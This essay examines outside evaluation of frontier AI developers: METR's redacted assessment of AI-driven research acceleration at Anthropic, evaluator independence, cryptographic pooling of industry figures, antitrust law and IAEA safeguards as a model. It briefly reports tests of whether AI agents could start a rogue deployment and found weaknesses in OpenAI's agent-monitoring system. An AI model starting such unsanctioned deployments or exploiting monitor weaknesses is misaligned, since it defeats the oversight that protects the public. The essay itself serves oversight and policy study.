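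The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and METR's assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

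Including other developers' models brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would make the headline figure less impressive, while the second would leave it largely intact.

METR therefore relied on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Scores for the newest unreleased models, which nobody outside the company could have supplied, made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. But Anthropic's progress had been fairly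 slow before late 2025, which would make any later period look faster by comparison, and its models were getting close to the maximum score on many of its benchmarks.

### How much of it was AI

METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration was a subjective guess as of October 2026, and METR stressed that it was uncertain. On the simplest reading, a speed-up of 1.9 means an extra 0.9 years of progress in a year, with AI responsible for about 0.7 of those years. Without AI's help, Anthropic would still have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

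METR guessed that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, before AI became the main one. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. That doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection, which concerns all the compute researchers use, including what they use for experiments.

In an interview, one researcher told METR that some ideas used to go untested because coding them would have taken a day or two, and that AI had made it practical to try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share of the speed-up, which is a reason for caution about a figure as precise as 80%.

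METR also held informal polls on the company's Slack, where staff voted with emoji. On average, they estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them personally work about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it needn't contradict the main estimate. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

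AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. This is probably the most important finding in the assessment for anyone worried about the feedback loop, but it is also one of the least precise.

### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic had a contractual right to redact non-public information from what METR published. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something, and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR used that right to report that most of its best evidence was missing and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table groups the main items by subject.

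| Subject | What METR could publish | What METR saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Growth in AECI scores, with the interval and alternative estimates | Key intermediate measures |
| Sources of progress | A guess at AI's overall share; a finding that training compute did not grow faster | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Obstacles | A judgement that AI can't yet do the most important parts of training alone | Details of bottlenecks |
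| Future progress | Researchers' reports of early signs of autonomous work | Details of forecasts |

The public version gives no figures for how much individual stages of training sped up, or how much of that speed-up came from AI. METR noted that some of the cuts were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's risk policy, publicly repeated the company's reason for the cuts, which was that the details could help rivals speed up. He also accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is persuasive for details about bottlenecks, because a rival that learned what was holding Anthropic back might avoid months of wasted work. It is less persuasive for a single total, such as the yearly gain from better algorithms, which Davidson needs to judge whether automated research would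 keep accelerating. A rival could not build anything from that number, though it might learn how far behind it was.

Nobody outside Anthropic could overrule a redaction. METR could only complain, because it had no equivalent of the review that the FRONTIER Act would allow. It complained mildly that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal," and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

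Which information is too dangerous to publish also seems to change quickly. Anthropic published its pretraining loss only a month after METR's report. Perhaps Anthropic made a sacrifice in December for the sake of common limits, or perhaps it had been too cautious in November. An independent arbiter with access to both documents could have judged which explanation was right.

### Three bargains with the same evaluator

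METR has accepted different terms for different jobs, sometimes from the same company. METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 four days after the acceleration report. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. The observations dated from September 23, nearly seven weeks earlier. METR relied on remote access to the model, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, and referred readers to the acceleration report for a broader view.

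The most ambitious of the earlier arrangements involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Each also supplied private information about how it used and monitored AI, and about trends in the pace of progress. METR wanted to know whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

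METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before planned publication but had no right to approve it. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on deals that had required approval.

| | Frontier Risk Report | Mythos 5.2 summary | Acceleration assessment |
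|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal models and private information from four companies | One model by remote access, a questionnaire and an interview | Internal data and about fifteen interviews at one company |
| Company's power over the text | Could withhold non-public facts but not block the report | Could review and edit | Could remove non-public facts but not change conclusions |
| What METR told readers | Redactions that it judged highly relevant | That Anthropic could edit the text | Important redactions, and whether findings depended on them |

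Companies in the four-company pilot could withdraw silently, for any reason, until they approved the release of their information. This could have distorted the result without leaving any trace. Imagine that 20 companies join such a scheme, ten of them have a serious problem, and half of those ten leave after seeing their private reports. The public report would cover 15 companies, five with a problem, so readers would think a third of the industry had a serious problem when the true figure was half. Requiring METR to name every company that joined would remove most of this danger without exposing trade secrets.

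METR acknowledged subtler pressures. It needs good working relationships with companies, and this affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right under a voluntary system, though a company that had promised the public an outside assessment would be embarrassed to lose its assessor.

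Avoiding comparisons between companies makes evidence of acceleration less informative. If research had sped up threefold at one company and hardly at all at another, comparing the two might show whether AI, hiring or compute was responsible. METR could look for such patterns privately, but other researchers couldn't.

### Who picks the evaluator

Companies choose which evaluators to let in. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio (which specialises in biological risks) and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models that anyone can download. OpenAI made agreements in November with Apollo, METR, Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models) and Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining the behaviour of AI models).

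Having several evaluators helps most when two of them see the same evidence. If one studies biology, another deception and a third the speed of research, each subject still depends on a single team's judgement. Even METR's staff did not all agree on the result at Anthropic. A second team reading the same files might have settled on 1.4 or 2.5, and the public would have learned from the difference.

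Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay for its evaluations. It accepts access and tokens from several companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its operational independence is more doubtful because it would find it hard to do its work without access.

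Accenture is a harder case because it also sells services that help businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so OpenAI is letting in a firm partly owned by a rival, a situation that Anthropic's standard doesn't cover. These ties don't show that either firm would slant its findings, but they do suggest that a list of approved evaluators needs someone other than the companies to maintain it.

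The prospect of a job at the company can compromise an evaluator as easily as fees can. METR disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had discussed a role at the company, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The problem will recur because few people can interpret this evidence and developers pay far more than nonprofits. Barring evaluators from joining the company for a year after an assessment would help, though it might also drive good people away from evaluation.

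METR has nonetheless disagreed with its hosts. In May it found the evidence in an Anthropic risk report inadequate, and in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR back in after the May finding, which is some evidence that criticism doesn't automatically end access, at least at a company that has made safety part of its reputation.

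### Bargaining over the right to publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Days later, OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence." The same month, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, backed a letter setting conditions for the evaluators the companies were offering to admit, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

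OpenAI and Anthropic supported independent reviews in public, but in private negotiations both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information. METR got better terms for its acceleration assessment, in which Anthropic could delete facts but not approve conclusions. An evaluator's independence may therefore depend on how much the company values the evaluator's reputation, which would put new evaluators at a disadvantage.

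The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator who has spent eleven weeks learning what works at one developer could be very useful to another, even without taking any files. OpenAI has dismissed researchers over alleged sharing with METR, so companies also worry about their own staff. According to Reuters, the safeguards under discussion included having employees observe evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

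Both measures would make the evaluation worse. An engineer who thinks the company is understating its use of AI is less likely to say so with a colleague listening. The ban on working for two companies at once would be tolerable if it applied only to individuals, since METR could send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI. If it applied to whole organisations, it would prevent the best evaluators from comparing companies, and there are too few others to replace them.

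Another person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property. This is especially true of acceleration, because anyone who learns how AI speeds up research at Anthropic also learns how to speed up research elsewhere. A biology evaluator can report that a model gives dangerous help without explaining how Anthropic trained it, but METR can't easily explain an acceleration without discussing its causes.

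### Ending the visit

A company can also narrow an evaluation without changing the report. Midway through METR's stay, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. The public now has Anthropic's own snapshot of its compute allocation, which METR has not verified. Bot Mutiny's account gives no reason for the change, and the reason may have been harmless, such as a shortage of staff time. But a company with something to hide could make the same decision, and the evaluator could report only that the check had not happened.

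Problems can also arise after the evaluator leaves. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that people can't trust, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. An evaluator with a permanent place in the company could check the fixes itself.

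OpenAI and Anthropic could make access harder to withdraw by signing multi-year agreements with evaluators that fix the list of data to be shared and require public notice if either side ends the agreement early. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That pledge still leaves a company free to replace a difficult evaluator with an easier one.

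### Trusting a conclusion without its evidence

People outside Anthropic have had to decide how much to trust METR. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's research has sped up a great deal or hardly at all. If METR would report a large speed-up 80% of the time when there was one and 20% of the time when there wasn't, such a report should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 80%. A sceptic might think that people who choose to work on AI risk would report a large speed-up half the time even when there wasn't one. The same report should raise the sceptic's confidence only to about 62%. If the evidence were published, the two readers could debate what it shows about Anthropic instead of how reliable METR is.

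An evaluator's findings are most convincing when they hurt the company that gave it access, but it's difficult to say what Anthropic wanted METR to find. Evidence of acceleration could have helped the company, which was preparing for what could be the largest share sale in history, because investors like fast progress. It would also have strengthened Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. But a regulator might react to the same evidence by restricting the company. Anthropic has said it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, which suggests that they weren't a very severe test of METR's independence.

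Even specialists can struggle to apply a conclusion whose details are missing. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold has two parts:

- progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research
- the increase is plausibly due to AI doing research, not to more compute or other inputs

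In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and had not seen the unredacted version. The conclusion may well be right, but METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that fastest rate was 20% above METR's average, doubling the average would be only 1.67 times the fastest rate. METR had itself noted that its historical period may have been unusually slow.

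Claims about bottlenecks are even harder for a reader to assess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to have found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and warned that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But Anthropic removed the details on bottlenecks, among other subjects. A reader can't tell whether METR examined ten possible bottlenecks and ruled them all out, or examined two and found the evidence unclear, and these cases would justify very different degrees of alarm.

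British MPs have run into the same difficulty. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying that the report was commercially sensitive and that sharing it risked speeding up other developers (White 2026). White accepted that withholding the report "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

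Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request, for a copy that the committee would keep confidential, and gave Anthropic until December 11. The chairman argued that good reasons for not publishing material don't justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee in confidence. That is hard to dispute, because rivals can't learn from a document they never see. Anthropic would need to show that the committee couldn't keep it secret.

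## The case for pooling totals that hide each company's figures

The British committee has promised to keep METR's report secret, and Anthropic has to decide whether to rely on that promise. It would not have to make that decision if the committee only wanted a figure for the whole industry, such as the average share of compute that developers spend on research run by AI. Each company would enter its own figure into a joint calculation that reveals only the result.

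Chan and colleagues suggested such totals for confidential reporting. They note that gains in compute efficiency are less sensitive when they describe the whole industry rather than one company. IFP suggests another figure that companies could pool, the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. The simplest way to pool figures is to have an accountant or trade body add them up. That works if every company trusts the collector, but cryptography can produce the same total without anyone collecting the figures.

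### Adding numbers nobody can see

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose companies A, B and C spend 20%, 35% and 50% of their compute on AI-run research. Each company splits its figure into three whole numbers from 0 to 999. It picks the first two at random and chooses the third so that the last three digits of their sum give its figure. Company A might split 20 into 412, 871 and 737, which add up to 2,020. It keeps 412 and sends one of the other two numbers to B and the other to C.

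| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum, dropping thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 412 | 871 | 737 | 20 |
| B's figure | 105 | 640 | 290 | 35 |
| C's figure | 933 | 268 | 849 | 50 |
| Total, dropping thousands | 450 | 779 | 876 | 105 |

B knows that one part of A's figure is 871 but can't infer anything about the figure from it, because the other two parts could bring the sum to any number. Each company then adds up the parts it holds and announces the result. The three results give a total of 105 and a mean of 35.

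That mean gives each company equal weight. If C had ten times as much compute as either rival, AI-run research would take 46% of their combined compute. To get this figure, the companies would enter amounts instead of percentages and run the calculation twice, once for AI-run research and once for all their compute.

### Wages in Boston

The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used this technique for about a decade to measure pay gaps. Employers supported the project but worried that handing over payroll data would expose them to lawsuits. According to *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), the outside bodies the council asked to hold the data had the same worry. Computer scientists at Boston University then offered to build a system in which nobody would hold the data.

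Lapets, Jansen and colleagues describe the design in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*. An employer enters its total pay by gender, ethnicity and job level on a web page, which adds a random number, or mask, to each entry. The university adds up the masked entries it receives. The council, which alone can decrypt the masks, then subtracts their sum to get the true total.

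In 2017 the calculation covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the area's workforce. White women earned 75 cents for every dollar white men earned, and Hispanic women earned 49 cents. The gender gap was larger than official statistics had suggested. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, the state has adopted the technique for reports that employers must file by law, so pooling doesn't have to be voluntary.

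The system has weaknesses that would matter more for AI companies. The university and the council could see every entry if they worked together, and only their reputations and the threat of legal liability deter them. They must also finalize their questions before each session, which typically lasts two weeks. An employer that notices its own mistake can resubmit during the session, but nobody else can spot an odd entry. In a related project with nine companies, one figure exceeded the system's limit of about 4.3 billion. The team fixed the problem without seeing the figure, though it inevitably learned that it was above the limit.

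Totals also reveal little about causes. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the gap shrank from 21 cents in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025, partly because men's pay had fallen. The researchers couldn't tell from the data why men's pay fell. Similarly, a holder that saw the average share of AI-run research jump couldn't tell why, whereas METR could ask Anthropic's engineers what had happened.

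### Too few companies to hide among

In Boston, each employer's figures are hidden among those of about a hundred others. But the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety body, has only six members, its director told Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

In a small group, the total itself reveals confidential information, even when the cryptography works perfectly. Company A can subtract its own 20 from a total of 105 and learn that B and C add up to 85. If A and B share their figures, they can subtract their combined 55 and learn that C's figure is exactly 50. A company that publishes its own figure, as Anthropic has done for its compute allocation, also makes its rivals' figures easier to work out. If a fourth company joins and the total rises from 105 to 165 while the other figures have barely changed, the newcomer's figure must be about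 60.

One remedy is to add random noise to the total, say a number between −15 and 15. A and B can then place C's figure only within a 30-point range, but the published mean may be wrong by up to 5 points, enough to hide a rise from 35% to 40%. With 100 companies, the same noise would shift the mean by no more than 0.15 points. Repeated publication also weakens the protection, because A and B could average several quarters' results to estimate C's figure more closely if it stayed steady.

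A formal guarantee costs far more accuracy. Under differential privacy, a standard method, the noise is large enough that no single company's entry can greatly change the probability of any published result. If "greatly" means by a factor of more than about 2.7, and entries can range from 0 to 100, the usual form of noise gives

typical error in the mean (standard deviation) = 141 ÷ number of companies.

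The error rises from 1.4 points with 100 companies to 24 with six and 47 with three, so the result is useless for an industry this small.

Delaying a figure makes it less useful to rivals, but also to the holder. If the average rises by 5 points a month, a three-month-old figure is 15 points too low.

A better remedy is to give the total only to the holder, so that the companies have nothing to subtract their own figures from. The holder would again have a secret to keep, but one industry total is much less useful to a spy than six companies' files. The public would learn nothing unless the holder later published the total.

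### What rivals may tell each other

Companies that receive a pooled total are exchanging information with competitors, which can break competition law. If airlines know the fares their rivals are planning, they can all raise prices without agreeing to. American Action Forum's *DOJ Revs Up Scrutiny of Information Exchanges* explains that current, forward-looking or company-level data make this coordination easier. Totals that hide each company's figures cause less concern.

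For nearly 30 years the United States had a safe harbour for such totals. Antitrust agencies wrote it for health care in the 1990s and later applied it to other industries, as WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) recounts. An exchange qualified if it met four conditions:

- a third party managed it
- the data were more than three months old
- at least five companies contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it
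- nobody could work out which company a figure came from

The Forum's six members could have met the third condition with a simple average, since each company would count for a sixth. A compute total would have failed it if one company owned more than a quarter of the compute.

The Justice Department withdrew the safe harbour on February 3, 2023, according to Venable's *DOJ Withdraws Past Guidance Including "Safety Zone" for Information Exchanges* (2023). The day before, a senior official, Doha Mekki, had argued that using a third party doesn't prevent harm to competition and that algorithms make old data more valuable, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges*. Mekki also worried that companies could use algorithms to reverse engineer rivals' data, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site. AI developers would presumably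 be better at this than hospitals.

The withdrawal did not ban exchanges. Courts can still weigh an exchange's benefits against its harm to competition, but companies can't be sure in advance that one is legally safe. AI developers have particular reason to be careful. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, as reported in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). A quarterly total showing how intensively the companies were pursuing research could help them police such an agreement, and a claimant's lawyers would make that argument.

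AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators had earlier tried to put a narrower exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

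Pooling may not need an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one even for joint slowdowns. Many would welcome guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already permits more joint safety work than the debate suggests. A pooling scheme should be much easier to approve than a slowdown, especially if only a government holder received the total, because the companies would then learn nothing about one another.

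### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The industry already has a way to exchange some secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all the Forum's members had signed by March 2025. The shared information goes only to members and covers flaws in models (such as ways of getting past their safeguards), attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

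Harmful capabilities include "model autonomy", so a company could use the agreement to warn rivals that a model can do research alone. The agreement doesn't mention how much of a company's research AI does, or how the company divides its compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of successful attacks on safeguards, under arrangements designed to comply with competition law. The Forum also planned a trial with AI companies that aren't members.

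The Forum could probably add pooled totals to these arrangements, but the industry funds it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and it would face the same doubts about its independence. Secure computation would let an industry body calculate the totals without seeing any company's figure, so its independence would matter less for secrecy. It would still matter a great deal for choosing the questions and definitions. Chan and colleagues warn that totals can mislead if companies measure things differently. One developer might count an experiment as AI-run if AI wrote the code, and another only if AI chose the experiment.

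### Checking what goes in

Secure computation hides the figures companies enter, but doesn't show that they are true. A company can attach a cryptographic proof that its entry lies between 0 and 100 without revealing the entry. This would catch some typing errors, but not a false entry within that range, such as 10 instead of 50.

To catch a false entry, a verifier would have to check it against what the company's chips had been doing. IFP describes several technologies that might allow this without exposing the work. A verifier could use meters in a data centre to infer the type of work from power use, secure chips could support claims about how a company used them, and automatic spot checks could rerun a small sample of the work to see whether it matched the company's description.

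These tools are better suited to checking how a company divides its compute than who does its research. A meter might distinguish training a model from serving customers, but an experiment draws the same power whether a person or an AI designed it. IFP's most relevant idea is an AI inspector, a system that would read a company's confidential records, answer an agreed question and then have its memory wiped. If both sides trusted it, the inspector could look for signs of who designed each experiment.

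None of this technology is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on it. IFP proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work under mock agreements and can win prizes for cheating without getting caught. Until the tools pass such a test, someone would have to inspect at least some of the underlying records, which pooling was meant to avoid.

### One company pulling ahead

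An average can mislead even when every figure is true. Suppose the three companies' shares change from 20%, 35% and 50% to 10%, 10% and 85%. The mean is still 35%, although company C has handed most of its research compute to AI. If six companies were at 30%, the mean would rise to 40% whether one company jumped to 90% or all six rose by ten points. The single jump is much closer to Cotra's fear of one developer getting far ahead in secret, and that developer would have the least reason to join a voluntary scheme.

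The Boston team built a second tool that can perform any calculation on hidden data, not just addition. Companies could use it to find the highest share, count how many shares exceed 80%, or name a company to the holder only if its share passes that threshold. These results would suit early warning much better than an average, but they would give up some of the secrecy that makes pooling attractive. If three companies took part and learned that one had passed 80%, each of the other two could narrow it down to two companies, and they could identify it by telling each other that they were below the threshold. The companies would also have to agree on the threshold in advance, and a developer at 79% would stay anonymous however fast its research was moving.

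## Whether an inspectorate can keep its members' secrets: the International Atomic Energy Agency

A pooled total doesn't show why a figure changed, so someone outside will probably have to see individual companies' secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has decades of experience with a similar job. It checks that states are not diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons, using a system of accounting, reporting and inspection called "safeguards". Some of the states it inspects are enemies of states on its governing board, so its record is a hard test of whether rivals can trust the same inspectors.

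### What states hand over

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The IAEA bases its agreements with them on a model text known as INFCIRC/153. A state divides its plants into accounting areas, records what enters and leaves each one, and reports the figures. Inspectors take measurements of their own and calculate

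material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 1,020 kg left. If inspectors find 1,017 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. That gap is no cause for alarm if the measurements are accurate only to within 5 kg, but it needs an explanation if they are accurate to within 1 kg. The agency's technical conclusion for each area is the amount unaccounted for and its margin of error, which reveals very little about how the plant works.

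Inspectors have to learn much more than that to reach the number. States give inspectors design information about their nuclear facilities. States that have adopted an Additional Protocol, based on a 1997 model called INFCIRC/540, must also declare some activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges.

A competitor could use the design of an enrichment plant to build a cheaper one, and a government could use it to make material for a bomb. An air force could use a list of buildings and stocks to choose targets. Industrial countries warned of the commercial danger while negotiating the treaty, and in 1967 the United States offered to open its own civilian plants to inspection to reassure them. Iran warned of the military danger in 2005.

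### The rules on secrecy

The IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, forbids staff to take instructions from any government or to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. Their duty of secrecy is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so an inspector who finds something wrong can still report it to the director general.

Paragraph 5 of the model agreement extends the duty to the agency as a whole. The agency may not give information it obtains under the agreement to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions:

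- It may give specific information to its Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit, and to staff who need it for their safeguards work, but only as far as necessary.
- It may publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

Under paragraph 8, the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state regards a design as particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study it on the state's premises. The state need not send a copy to Vienna, provided it keeps the design available for inspectors to examine again.

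A state can also reject a proposed inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board.

The Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit more places, so it has further protections. Under Article 7, a state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercially sensitive information, to keep weapons-related knowledge from spreading, or to meet safety and security requirements. In practice, the state might cover a machine, switch off a screen or agree on a route through the building with inspectors. These arrangements must not stop the agency from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a strict system for protecting secrets, including confidentiality conditions in staff employment and procedures for handling breaches.

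The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) reproduces a letter in which Iran quoted these rules and complained that the agency was not following them. The letter also cites the staff regulations, which forbid employees to use what they know for private advantage and still bind them after they leave. Departing staff must confirm that they are not taking confidential safeguards documents. Under a system the Board endorsed in 1997, a state can ask the agency to classify a document as confidential, and the agency may not declassify it without that state's consent.

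These promises are standard, not a concession to Iran. The protocol published by the UK government (2024) has the same wording about taking "every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. Their weakness is enforcement, because a former inspector who broke the rules might already have left Vienna for a country with no interest in punishing the offence.

### Letting inspectors into the centrifuge halls

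The hardest argument about industrial secrets concerned gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Large groups of linked centrifuges, called cascades, can enrich uranium to the 3–5% that most power reactors use. With different piping or repeated passes, the same machines can enrich it to about 90%, which is weapons grade.

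The owners had good reason to be protective. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch supplier to the industry, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme. That leak came from inside the industry, but it showed how much harm one person with access could do.

Inspectors asked to enter a centrifuge plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, owned by a British, Dutch and West German partnership, and the operator refused. An agency official recalls the episode in *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a transcript from PNNL, an American national laboratory. The official says that inspectors could work outside the plant, but could not then give any assurance that it was not diverting uranium or enriching it further. They could weigh every declared cylinder going in and out, and the books would still balance if the operator was also feeding in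 undeclared uranium.

*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) describes more than a decade of deadlock over questions like this one. In November 1980, to end the deadlock, six holders of centrifuge technology (Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia) began a joint project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate.

Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) prepared *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* as an American contribution to the project, based on a plant under construction in Ohio. They considered 290 combinations of instruments, places and levels of access, judged 84 practicable, and ended up with ten candidate strategies. The options for measuring radiation differed mainly in how often an inspector had to go inside.

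| Arrangement | Who enters the sensitive area | State of the method in 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors install and service fixed monitors | Inspectors, regularly | Similar to sealed cameras already in use at spent-fuel pools |
| Inspectors install fixed monitors; plant staff replace sealed parts | Inspectors, less often | No inspectorate had tried it |
| Plant staff install and service fixed monitors; inspectors check the signals remotely | Plant staff | Nobody had tried it |
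| Inspectors carry portable instruments | Inspectors | Normal practice at fuel factories |
| Plant staff carry sealed portable instruments while the inspector waits outside | Plant staff | The most difficult technically, and possibly impracticable |

Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, reports that after two and a half years of study the six holders chose to allow inspectors "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade areas. Inspectors make a limited number of visits to the halls, without advance notice, and do the rest of their work outside. An operator has about two hours to admit them, which is long enough to cover something sensitive but too short to rebuild a cascade.

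Surprise makes a small number of visits go further. If inspectors make *n* visits a year on random days, and an operator needs *d* days to make weapons-grade uranium and hide the traces, then

chance of at least one visit during that time = 1 − (1 − *d*/365)^*n*.

If an inspectorate makes 12 visits a year on random dates, the chance that at least one falls during a 30-day operation is about 64%. For a 60-day operation, it is about 88%. An operator who knew the dates could work between visits.

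Under the agreement that the project reached on February 4, 1983, the approach was also to apply equally to all technology holders, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards*. No company would have to worry that inspectors were learning its secrets while a foreign rival refused inspection.

Walker found that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, though allies, spent much of the first year failing to agree on a common position. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo. The eventual agreement covered only plants that existed, were under construction or were firmly planned, and analysts later argued that much larger ones would need a fresh study. But the agreement has lasted, and *Uranium Enrichment Safeguards*, a 2017 document from Los Alamos National Laboratory, still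 lists unannounced visits to cascade halls among the standard measures. There is no well-known case of an inspector passing on a centrifuge secret learned on one of these visits, though such a leak might never become public.

### How a finding reaches the Security Council

Secrecy would defeat the purpose of inspection if the agency could never tell anyone that a state had broken the rules. The Statute therefore sets out a route for bad news:

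1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the director general.
2. The director general passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board calls on the state to put matters right.
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all the agency's members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

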